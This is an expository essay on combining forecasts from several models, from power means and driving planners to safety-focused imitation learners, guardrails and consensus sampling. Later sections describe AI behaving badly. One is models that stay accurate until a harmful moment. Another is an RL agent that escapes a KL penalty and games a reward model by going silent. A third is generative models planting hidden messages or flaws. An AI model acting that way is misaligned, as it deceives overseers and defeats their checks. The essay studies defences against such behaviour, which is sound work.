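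The geometric mean gains the same amount in both cases because its gain over the members' average is −log Z_0 for every outcome. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) prove that the rescaled geometric mean is the only forecast that maximizes the smallest such gain across all outcomes. A maximin argument can therefore lead to the geometric mean if the worst case is taken over outcomes rather than models. With a quadratic score instead of a logarithmic one, the same argument leads to the arithmetic mean.

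The minimum can lose much more when models are far apart. Suppose two models predict a position with normal densities of standard deviation 1, centred on −2.5 and 2.5. If the true position is 2.5, their log-densities average −7.17, while the rescaled minimum has a log-density of −9.03. The published proof for negative orders leaves out the rescaling constant Z_r, which raises the minimum's log-density. The conclusion still holds, because for widely separated models the loss from taking the minimum is about twice the gain from rescaling.

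At the midpoint, the same rescaling raises the density from 0.018 to 1.41. The minimum is therefore highest at a point to which both models assign a low density. This prediction is good if the truth tends to lie between the models, but bad if it tends to lie near or beyond one of them.

Razafindralambo and colleagues simulated both situations, using models centred on −3.5 and 3.5 with standard deviation 1.8, and outcomes centred on zero. Negative orders did worse than the average member when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 4, but every order, including the minimum, did better when it was between 1 and 3. The minimum goes from better to worse than the average member when the outcomes' standard deviation reaches about 3.4.

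### Results on images and text

They then tested the rules on neural networks. For each task they trained five ensembles of ten networks, which differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training data.

| Data | Task | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions, 7 classes | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film reviews | 0.6 to 1 |

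The best order was within the guaranteed range on two tasks and slightly above it on CIFAR-100. Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean was better on every task. The arithmetic mean was less suitable for the skin lesion images, about two thirds of which belong to one class.

The minimum predicted worse than the individual networks, especially on CIFAR-100. A single network that gives the true class a very low probability can make the combined forecast poor, and this is more likely with ten networks and 100 classes. Planners typically use smaller ensembles, for which the minimum is less pessimistic, so the drop in accuracy might also be smaller.

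Taking the maximum, the optimistic rule, can fail too. Another test on CIFAR-100 used several copies of one classifier, with slight changes to each copy's scores for every class except the true one. The copies agreed closely on the true class and differed on the rest, and the maximum was the worst rule. Independently trained networks seldom agree in this way, so this test is weak evidence about ordinary ensembles.

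### Predicting well and choosing well

These results are not direct evidence against using the minimum to choose plans. Dividing by Z_r doesn't change the ranking of plans within a scene, with or without a goal term. The theorem concerns the score of the plan the expert goes on to drive, whereas a planner uses only its top-ranked plan.

A forecast can have a good log score and still rank a terrible plan as the most likely. Suppose that at a fork in the road, experts turn left 50% of the time, turn right 49% of the time, and hit the traffic island 1% of the time. An even forecast gives left 33%, right 33% and the island 34%. A lopsided forecast gives left 90% and the others 5% each. The even forecast has the better expected log score, −1.11 compared with −1.55, because it gives right turns a much higher probability, but a planner that chose that forecast's most likely option would drive into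 the island.

Driving experiments also show that more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to better driving. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, paired six learned predictors of other vehicles' movements with two planners in 50 simulated scenes. With one planner, which prepares for several possible futures, the predictor ranked fifth for accuracy produced the best driving, scoring 0.850 compared with 0.837 for the most accurate predictor. That lead is small, so the result is better evidence that extra accuracy brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

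A plan's closeness to human driving can be just as misleading. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that one model's plans lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in runs that the car completed. The two groups of runs may have differed in roads or speeds, so closeness did not necessarily cause the collisions.

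A test on recorded scenes predicts driving better if it measures the quality of the plan. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between such a score and simulated driving across only eight systems. Of the score's components, progress along the route was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Systems that gave up progress for safety did well on the recorded scenes but lost points in simulation for slow driving and timeouts. A planner that uses the minimum rule could have the same problem if its low-risk plans are also slow.

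### How one model's scale can decide the choice

One weakness of the minimum does affect planning. It compares raw scores from different models, so its choice depends on how each model scales its scores. In the delivery van example, suppose all of model 1's densities are divided by 100. They become 0.009 for overtaking, 0.006 for edging out and 0.002 for waiting, and each is now its plan's lowest score. The minimum rule therefore switches from waiting to overtaking. Model 1 ranks the plans as before, but its scores alone now determine the choice, and model 3's very low score for overtaking has no effect.

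The minimum rule switches from waiting to edging out once model 1's scores are divided by more than 3.3, and to overtaking once they are divided by more than 60. With the geometric mean, dividing model 1's scores by 100 divides every plan's combined score by 4.6, so the ranking cannot change.

A proper density can be 100 times lower over all the candidates, because they fill only a small part of the space of plans. The model might put most of its probability on a manoeuvre that no candidate contains, such as reversing out of the street. The density can't be 100 times lower everywhere, because it must integrate to 1 over all plans.

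A slight difference in confidence can have the same effect. Suppose two models predict the same path of 40 positions, or 80 coordinates, with normal densities, but one model's standard deviations are 10% larger. Its density at the predicted path is lower by a factor of 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. This wider model gives the lower score to every plan whose root-mean-square deviation from that path, over the coordinates, is less than about 1.05 when measured in the narrower model's standard deviations.

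The least confident model tends to set the minimum near the models' preferred plans, and the most confident model tends to set it far from them. This is harmless if the models rank the plans alike. If they don't, a small difference in confidence can keep the minimum from reflecting one model's low ranking of a leading plan. The problem can be larger for scorers that don't produce densities, because their scores may not share a scale.

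### Remedies for differences in scale

The most direct remedy is calibration. The designer compares each model's predictions with held-out expert plans, and widens or narrows its densities until their spread matches how far the experts' plans fall from the predictions. But the held-out plans usually come from familiar scenes, so the scales may differ again in unfamiliar ones.

Other remedies change the aggregation operator. The table applies several of them to the delivery van example, with the original scores and with model 1's scores divided by 100:

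| Rule | Choice with original scores | Choice with model 1 divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Wait | Overtake |
| Harmonic mean | Wait | Edge out |
| Second-lowest score | Overtake | Wait |
| Lowest score relative to each model's best | Edge out | Edge out |
| Worst rank | Edge out | Edge out |
| Geometric mean | Edge out | Edge out |

Softer operators such as the harmonic mean reduce the influence of the lowest score but still depend on the scale of each model's densities. Among the power means, only the geometric mean gives the same ranking of plans when one model's densities all change by the same factor. It is still sensitive to overconfidence, which stretches a model's log-likelihoods instead of shifting them. Doubling model 3's log-likelihoods would change the plan with the highest geometric mean from edging out to waiting.

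Dropping each plan's lowest score protects against a badly scaled model, but it also discards a correct low score that only one model assigns. With the original scores, it makes the planner overtake the van despite model 3's low score for that plan. Ranking the plans within each model solves the scale problem by ignoring how large the score differences are. The planner then chooses edging out because no model ranks it last, and it would still do so if model 3 scored edging out barely higher than overtaking.

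Dividing each model's scores by its own highest score among the candidates is the same as minimax regret on log-likelihoods. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for regret because a plain worst case can be dominated by whichever situation has the most noise. In their example, a number is either always 0.1 or equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task is to estimate its mean, with squared error as the loss, and the only estimates available are 0.3 and 0.6:

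| Estimate | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax loss selects 0.6, although 0.3 is much closer to 0.1 and only slightly further from the other mean, 0.5. In the noisy case, 0.25 of the loss is unavoidable, and regret subtracts it. Similarly, dividing a model's scores by its best score removes any penalty that applies to every candidate under that model.

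Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which regret does worse. One option has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two situations, a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Minimax regret picks the first option, which can lose 0.9, because its loss in the first situation is slightly lower than the second option's. Minimax loss picks the second option, which loses just over 0.5 at most, and they consider this arguably the right choice.

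No rule in the table chooses to wait both with the original scores and after model 1's scale changes, so a designer who wants the caution of the minimum first needs to put the models on a common scale.

### Setting an acceptable level of error

Another way to limit conservatism is to decide first how much performance to give up, and then look for protection. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) does this for classifiers whose classes may become more or less common after training. The method sets the weights in the ensemble, which is a weighted arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities.

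The designer sets a target error τ, slightly above the lowest error the ensemble can reach on ordinary data. Let R(w, q) be the expected error with weights w if the classes occur with frequencies q, and let D(q, q_ref) be the relative entropy between these frequencies and the usual ones. The ensemble's fragility is the smallest κ, at least zero, for which

```
R(w, q)  ≤  τ + κ D(q, q_ref)     for every q
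```

The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility. Error may exceed the target after a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. A standard worst-case method needs a limit on the size of the shift and gives no guarantee for shifts beyond it. Setting the limit too high makes the weights too conservative.

Suppose two classes are equally common and the target error is 0.45. One set of weights has errors of 0.20 and 0.60 on the two classes, for an average of 0.40. Another has errors of 0.35 and 0.47, for an average of 0.41. Their fragilities are about 0.38 and 0.03, so the method selects the second set, whose errors are more even, despite its slightly higher average. The calculation uses the entropy-penalised adversary from robust control, which reweights classes instead of models. κ corresponds to the penalty λ, and the designer sets it indirectly by choosing the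 target error.

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models on several tasks. For two of them, sorting film reviews by sentiment (SST-5) and questions by type (TREC), they made the hardest class more common, until the test contained nothing else. The table compares their accuracy with that of weights that minimise average error, and of weights from a standard worst-case method:

| Task and test data | Average error | Worst case | Robust satisficing |
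|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, no shift | 52.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| SST-5, hardest class only | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| TREC, no shift | 78.5% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| TREC, hardest class only | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |

On SST-5, robust satisficing lowers accuracy by 4.9 points without a shift and raises it by 8.0 points under the most severe one, compared with minimising average error. If these were the only two possible situations, the method would improve expected accuracy when the severe shift had a probability above 38%. On TREC, the threshold is about 16%. Cetinkaya and colleagues deliberately set loose targets to get the most protection. On SST-5, a stricter target reduced both the accuracy lost on ordinary data and the protection against shifts. The method still sacrifices some accuracy for protection, but the designer can control how much by setting the target.

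They also added four members whose probabilities were far too extreme or far too even. Average accuracy over all the shifts fell from 40.3% to 38.5% on SST-5 and hardly changed on TREC. Learned weights can reduce the influence of a badly scaled member, which the minimum rule cannot do. However, the weights are the same for every input, so they don't change when a normally reliable model fails in one unusual scene.

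### Using calibration to limit the worst case

Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, keep the maximin rule but use evidence to decide which possibilities it must cover. They assume only that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that it rains on a third of the days when the forecaster gives rain a probability of one third. The decision-maker considers every pattern of rain for which all the forecasters would be calibrated, and chooses the actions with the best worst-case payoff.

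In their example, two forecasters cover the same season, divided into three equal parts:

| Part of the season | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Actual share of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 gives 2/3 only in the first part, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Forecaster 1 gives 1/3 throughout the first two parts, so the shares of rainy days in these parts must average 1/3, which means it never rains in the middle part. Every power mean of the forecasts for the middle part is still 1/3, because both forecasts are 1/3. Combining the forecasts one day at a time loses information that they contain together.

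Calibration usually leaves several patterns possible, and the maximin rule protects against the worst of them. Guo and colleagues prove that with exact calibration, the guaranteed payoff is never lower than the payoff from following the best single forecaster, though it can be lower than what someone who knows how the forecasts arise could earn. In one of their examples, the rule guarantees 23/14 per period, while a fully informed Bayesian would earn 5/3, about 1.4% more. Following the better of the two forecasters alone would also earn 23/14, so the rule gains nothing from the other forecaster in this example.

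This approach partly answers the objection that random seeds determine an ensemble's uncertainty set, because it builds the set from evidence about how reliable the forecasts are. Standard linear programming can find the best actions, but the number of possible combinations of forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of forecasters. The method also needs the same combinations to recur many times, whereas a planner's scores vary continuously and an unfamiliar scene may occur only once. If calibration is off by up to ε, the guaranteed payoff per period may fall below that of the best single forecaster by up to 4εU, where U is the largest possible gain or loss. Distribution shift, when the planner most needs the guarantee, can make ε large.

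## An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

When several models disagree about what an expert would do, the lowest probabilities they give to each possible action add up to less than 1. A forecaster can rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), the shortfall is instead the probability that the learner asks for help. The demonstrator it imitates, such as a human expert, then chooses the action.

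Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the situation restarts repeatedly, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, even in training. The learner begins with no observations of the demonstrator and learns while it acts, so the effects of an early mistake could be permanent.

### Turning disagreement into a question

Suppose there are two possible actions and two models of the demonstrator:

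| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Learner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The learner takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and asks with the probability left over. If π_k(a) is the probability of action a under model k, then

```
P(take a unaided) = min over k of π_k(a)
θ = P(ask) = 1 − Σ over a of [ min over k of π_k(a) ]
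```

With two models, θ is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The smaller of two numbers p and q is (p + q − |p − q|)/2, so the minimums add up to 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences, and θ is half that sum. In the example, both differences are 0.3, so θ is 0.3. With more models, θ is at least the distance between the two that are furthest apart.

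Unlike a planner that uses the minimum rule, this learner picks at random and can decline to act. In the delivery van example, if overtaking, edging out and waiting are the only options and each model's three scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the lowest probabilities for the three options are 0.04, 0.22 and 0.12. These add up to 0.38, so the learner asks for help the remaining 62% of the time. AdaRIP's variance threshold applies only to the chosen plan, whereas θ also depends on disagreement about the options the learner doesn't take.

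### Why each step is safe

Let π_d(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a. If the true demonstrator is among the models, the minimum probability they assign to a cannot exceed π_d(a). The learner therefore never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

The demonstrator's answers add to this probability. In total,

```
P(a) = min over k of π_k(a) + θ π_d(a)  ≤  (1 + θ) π_d(a)
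```

If model 1 is right in the example, action 2 happens with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, compared with 0.3 under the demonstrator alone. This is the largest increase that the inequality allows. An action can therefore become somewhat more common, but one that the demonstrator never takes still never happens. An imitator that follows the arithmetic mean of its models lacks this protection, because it sometimes takes any action that at least one model gives a positive probability.

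### Which models count as plausible

The learner starts with a large collection of models and a prior weight w(π) for each. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule:

```
w(π | history)  ∝  w(π) × Π π(a_t | history before t)
```

The product runs only over the steps at which the learner asked, because its own actions carry no new information about the demonstrator. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps the n-th one if

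```
w_n  ≥  α (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n)
```

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values keep more models. If the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, then α = 0.1 keeps only the first two, because the third weight, 0.09, is less than a tenth of the first three weights' sum, 0.99. Lowering α to 0.05 also keeps the third. With α = 1, only the heaviest model remains and the learner never asks for help. The set contains at most 1/α models, because the n-th heaviest model holds at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n.

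Evidence therefore determines which models can lower an action's probability. Suppose the two models in the first example start with equal weights and model 1 is right. With α = 0.01, the learner needs about 25 answers on average to drop model 2. It asks at 30% of the steps, so getting those answers takes a little over 80 steps. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it needs about 175 answers and nearly 600 steps.

With a larger α, the learner asks fewer questions, but a run of misleading answers is more likely to remove the right model. In this example, only the wrong model would then remain, so the learner would stop asking and never get the evidence it needs to correct itself. Choi and Li's surveillance planner has a similar weakness, since it never restores a threat type it has removed.

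### What the theorems guarantee

In their theorems, Cohen and colleagues assume that the number of actions is finite and that the demonstrator can always answer. They also assume that the demonstrator's true policy belongs to a countable set of models and has a prior weight w_d above zero. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated and need never repeat itself.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the right model ever leaves the plausible set is at most α/w_d. The model stays in the set as long as its weight is at least α, so it can leave only if 1 divided by its weight rises above 1/α. This quantity does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. With α = 0.01 and w_d = 0.5, the chance of losing the right model is at most 2%.

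A second theorem limits how much the learner asks. If |A| is the number of actions and θ_t the probability of asking at step t, then

```
E[ θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + ... ]  ≤  |A| (24/w_d + 12) / α³
```

The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t at every step, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and keep asking after that. But the theorem implies that the expected number of questions in t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the share of steps with a question falls towards zero.

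The learner also comes to resemble the demonstrator. As long as the right model is in the set, the gaps between the demonstrator's probability of taking each action and the learner's probability of taking it without help add up to exactly θ, so they shrink as θ falls.

The last theorem concerns events, such as a crash, that may result from many actions together. It requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who objects to advice because it came from a machine would violate this condition. Applying the one-step inequality repeatedly shows that a sequence of events is at most (1 + θ_0)(1 + θ_1)(1 + θ_2)... times as likely under the learner as under the demonstrator. While the right model stays in the set, the learner will never cause an event that the demonstrator would never cause.

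The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely, because the learner might ask unusually often in just those histories that lead to the event. Let p be the event's probability over t steps under the demonstrator, and s the right-hand side of the limit on asking. The probability that the event happens while the right model stays in the set is then at most

```
t² s / (27 x³),    where x solves  x eˣ = (t² s / p)^(1/3) / 3
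```

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, α = 0.01, w_d = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, it reaches 1% only when p is about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem shows that rare events stay rare in principle, but the limit is far too loose for designing a real system.

### Restaurants for fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also built a small simulation in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own preferences do.

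With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked for help 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation at only three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help at about 4% of those steps.

One run shows how cautious this α makes the learner. After 1,000 steps, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.22 to a recommendation, but the learner used 0.11, which came from a model with a posterior weight of only about one in four million.

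The simulation shows that the learner can become nearly self-sufficient, even though the theorem's limit on asking is useless here. With equal prior weights, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The simulation is weaker evidence of safety, because twenty runs without a loss are compatible with losing a client in up to 14% of runs, at the usual 95% level. It also doesn't show that clients stayed because of the minimum, since the true model was in the collection by design and there was no averaging imitator for comparison.

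### Choosing α and paying for answers

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w_d, but they have no general method for estimating w_d. Since α must be smaller than w_d, the limit on requests for help grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w_d. They suggest reducing this problem by letting the demonstrator act alone at first and using the resulting weights as the new prior. This works well if the demonstrator's early actions rule out many models, but not if most models make similar predictions at first.

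Computation is another obstacle. The collection could contain every program that runs in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. The learner would then be computable in principle, but no real computer could search so many programs. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, even the plausible set could contain up to 100 trillion models. The four or five networks in a driving ensemble are a very crude substitute.

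Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post in which Cohen presented the work, mainly disputed how many questions the learner would have to ask. They worried about a model that predicts the demonstrator well until a moment when a false prediction would do great harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w_d. In a simplified version, each of a thousand equally weighted models is wrong at a single step, which is different for each model. Each answer rules out only one model, so the learner has to ask about a thousand times.

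Cohen agreed with the arithmetic but thought the case was unrealistic, because a typical observation should rule out a large share of the wrong models. If each answer ruled out half of them, about 40 answers would be enough to eliminate a trillion models. Christiano replied that this would stop once only competent harmful models were left, since they would very rarely make mistakes.

Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, proposed a way to ask for help less often. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* preserves her full sketch, which covers two actions and deterministic models. The learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes the action with more weight if no surviving model predicts the other one, or if the difference in weight exceeds ε, the most total weight that harmful models could have. Otherwise it asks for help. This rule resembles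 averaging more than taking the minimum, because models with enough combined weight can overrule one that disagrees. It is safe only if ε is a valid upper bound and the remaining models are safe without the harmful ones.

If the right model's prior weight is at least δ, Kosoy's rule needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Christiano accepted this for the simple case but thought that ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. No one in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio. Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, have since questioned the danger itself. Their *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) disputes six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

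Each question also takes time. Filos and colleagues allowed four seconds for a driver to react, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 56 metres. Unlike a travel agency, a car in traffic needs a safe way to wait for an answer. Christiano raised the further problem that many systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

### An agent that respects precedent

Taking the minimum over plausible models came from an earlier agent that pursues rewards instead of imitating. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes this agent, which has a posterior over models of the world. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This is Wald's maximin with an uncertainty set that depends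 on the evidence.

A purely pessimistic agent would avoid anything new and learn little, so this agent can hand decisions to a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor acts if its expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of calling on the mentor goes to zero.

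The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause such an event. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events or even recognise them.

The proof uses a model of the world that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The two models make the same predictions until then, so observations don't change their relative weights. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays in the set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes another action or asks the mentor for help.

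If the true model's prior weight is w and the gloomy model's is c times as large, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c w). With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, guaranteeing a 95% chance of avoiding failure requires β to be at least 0.9999995. The theorem also applies to harmless events. There is a gloomy model for taking an unfamiliar turning for the first time, so the agent leaves that to the mentor as well. This caution protects the agent from unknown dangers, but it also misses any unknown benefits of new actions until a mentor has tried them.

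The agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor, even if β is very high. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent learns that heads is better and chooses it more than half the time, so an observer can eventually tell them apart. This is an advantage if the reward measures what the designers want. But if the randomness of the mentor's choices matters for some other reason, the agent can remove it while taking only actions that the mentor might also take.

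### Asking without a posterior

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in guarantees such as the pessimistic agent's mentor-level reward. These guarantees compare how the agent and the mentor would do from the agent's current state, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects counts as a success if the mentor could do no better from there.

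Plaut and colleagues compare the two from the same starting point instead. Their agent measures how far the present state is from those in which the mentor has already helped, and asks for help when the distance is too large. It has no posterior and does not take a minimum over models. The main assumption is that knowledge carries over between similar states. They prove that the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even if some errors are irreversible and no state ever occurs twice.

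The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n needed to describe a state grows. After T steps, the upper bound on average loss is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. The work shows that safe learning with a mentor doesn't depend on the minimum rule, but this approach needs a good measure of similarity instead of the right model.

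### Staying close to an average can fail

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. To prevent strange behaviour, they penalise the new policy for moving away from the imitator, called the base policy. They usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. If the base policy gives an action probability q, an agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats from the base policy.

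Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how penalizing KL divergence from a base policy can fail when that policy is a Bayesian average of models. Suppose the demonstrator would never press a certain button, but the average gives pressing it a probability of 1% because some models don't rule it out. A policy that always presses the button then has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the average, although its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

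Their main theorem shows that such openings are easy to find. For every model of the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identently until some new event happens and then pursues the reward by any means. The demonstrator's past actions fit both models equally well, so the average keeps some weight on the second. An agent can therefore wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then follow a nearly reward-maximising policy while its KL divergence from the average stays limited. More data about the demonstrator hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. A similar construction protects the pessimistic agent, whose untested model predicts disaster, but here the untested model predicts that the demonstrator would pursue the reward, and averaging lets the agent act on that prediction.

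Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats at the start, but staying silent afterwards used little more. With 10 nats, the agent managed to go silent only some of the time.

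GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test the theorem, and Mixtral is only loosely comparable to a Bayesian average.

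The remedy is to use as the base policy the lowest probability that any plausible model gives each action. If the right model is in the set, this minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's probability. A policy's divergence from the minimum is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The button example becomes safe if one plausible model gives the button zero probability.

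Because the minimums add up to less than 1, an agent that always has to act uses up its budget even when it behaves as normally as possible. With the probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 from the first example, each step uses at least log(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats, so a budget of 10 nats lasts at most 28 steps. The agent must therefore be able to ask for help instead of acting. A related method, consensus sampling, declines to answer when several generative models agree too little.

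No experiment has tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute the minimum over a realistic posterior. An ensemble is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

### The highest plausible probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the worst-case probability of harm instead of the worst-case likelihood of an action. Their system keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the highest probability among the plausible theories exceeds a limit.

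Suppose three equally plausible theories put the probability of harm at 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2. A limit of 0.1 would allow the action if applied to the average, 0.067, but would block it if applied to the highest value. The set of plausible theories is defined as in the imitator, with the same parameter α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest value is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The designers must still supply information about what counts as harm.

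*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a related guardrail for an AI system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with giving no prediction. A high risk of harm that exists either way therefore doesn't trigger the guardrail. The posterior can include several readings of a plain-language definition of harm, so the guardrail can take cautious readings into account.

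Bengio and colleagues compared the worst case with averaging in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines their average rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With α near zero, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were low. With α near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with lower reward and more deaths, and sometimes with higher reward and fewer deaths. The game has 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005, towards the end of the range where the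 guardrail blocks almost everything.

A limit on the risk of each action can also be too loose for a whole game. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that limit would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

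## Consensus sampling: combining generative models that may be unsafe

A program written by an AI model can contain a security flaw that no reviewer will find, and an ordinary-looking picture can carry a hidden message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore proposes comparing the probabilities that several models give an output, instead of inspecting the output. A model that plants a message usually gives its own output a far higher probability than other models do. Consensus sampling favours outputs that several models could have produced, and abstains if it doesn't find one. In its most cautious form, it samples outputs in proportion to the lowest probability that any of the models gives them.

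### Drawing an output and testing it

The designer supplies k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are safe. In each round, it picks one of the k models at random, draws an output y from it, and computes the probability of y under every model. It then accepts y with probability

```
[ (p_(1)(y) + ... + p_(s)(y)) / s ]  /  [ (p_1(y) + ... + p_k(y)) / k ]
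```

where p_(1)(y) is the lowest of the k probabilities, p_(2)(y) the next lowest, and so on. The numerator is the mean of the s smallest probabilities and the denominator is the mean of all k, so the ratio never exceeds 1. After R rejections the algorithm abstains.

Suppose there are two models, one safe and one unsafe, and s is 1. Only three outputs are possible:

| Output | Safe model | Unsafe model | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance of returning it in one round |
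|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm never accepts output 3, because the safe model gives it zero probability. Each round succeeds with probability 0.4, so the algorithm abstains after three rounds with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. When it answers, it returns output 1 three quarters of the time and output 2 otherwise.

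The last column is the lower of the two models' probabilities because the chance of drawing y is the mean of all k probabilities, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance ratio. The chance of returning y in one round is therefore the mean of its s smallest probabilities. This is the minimum when s = 1 and the arithmetic mean when s = k, in which case the algorithm accepts every draw. For s in between, it is the average of the lowest probabilities, similar to CVaR.

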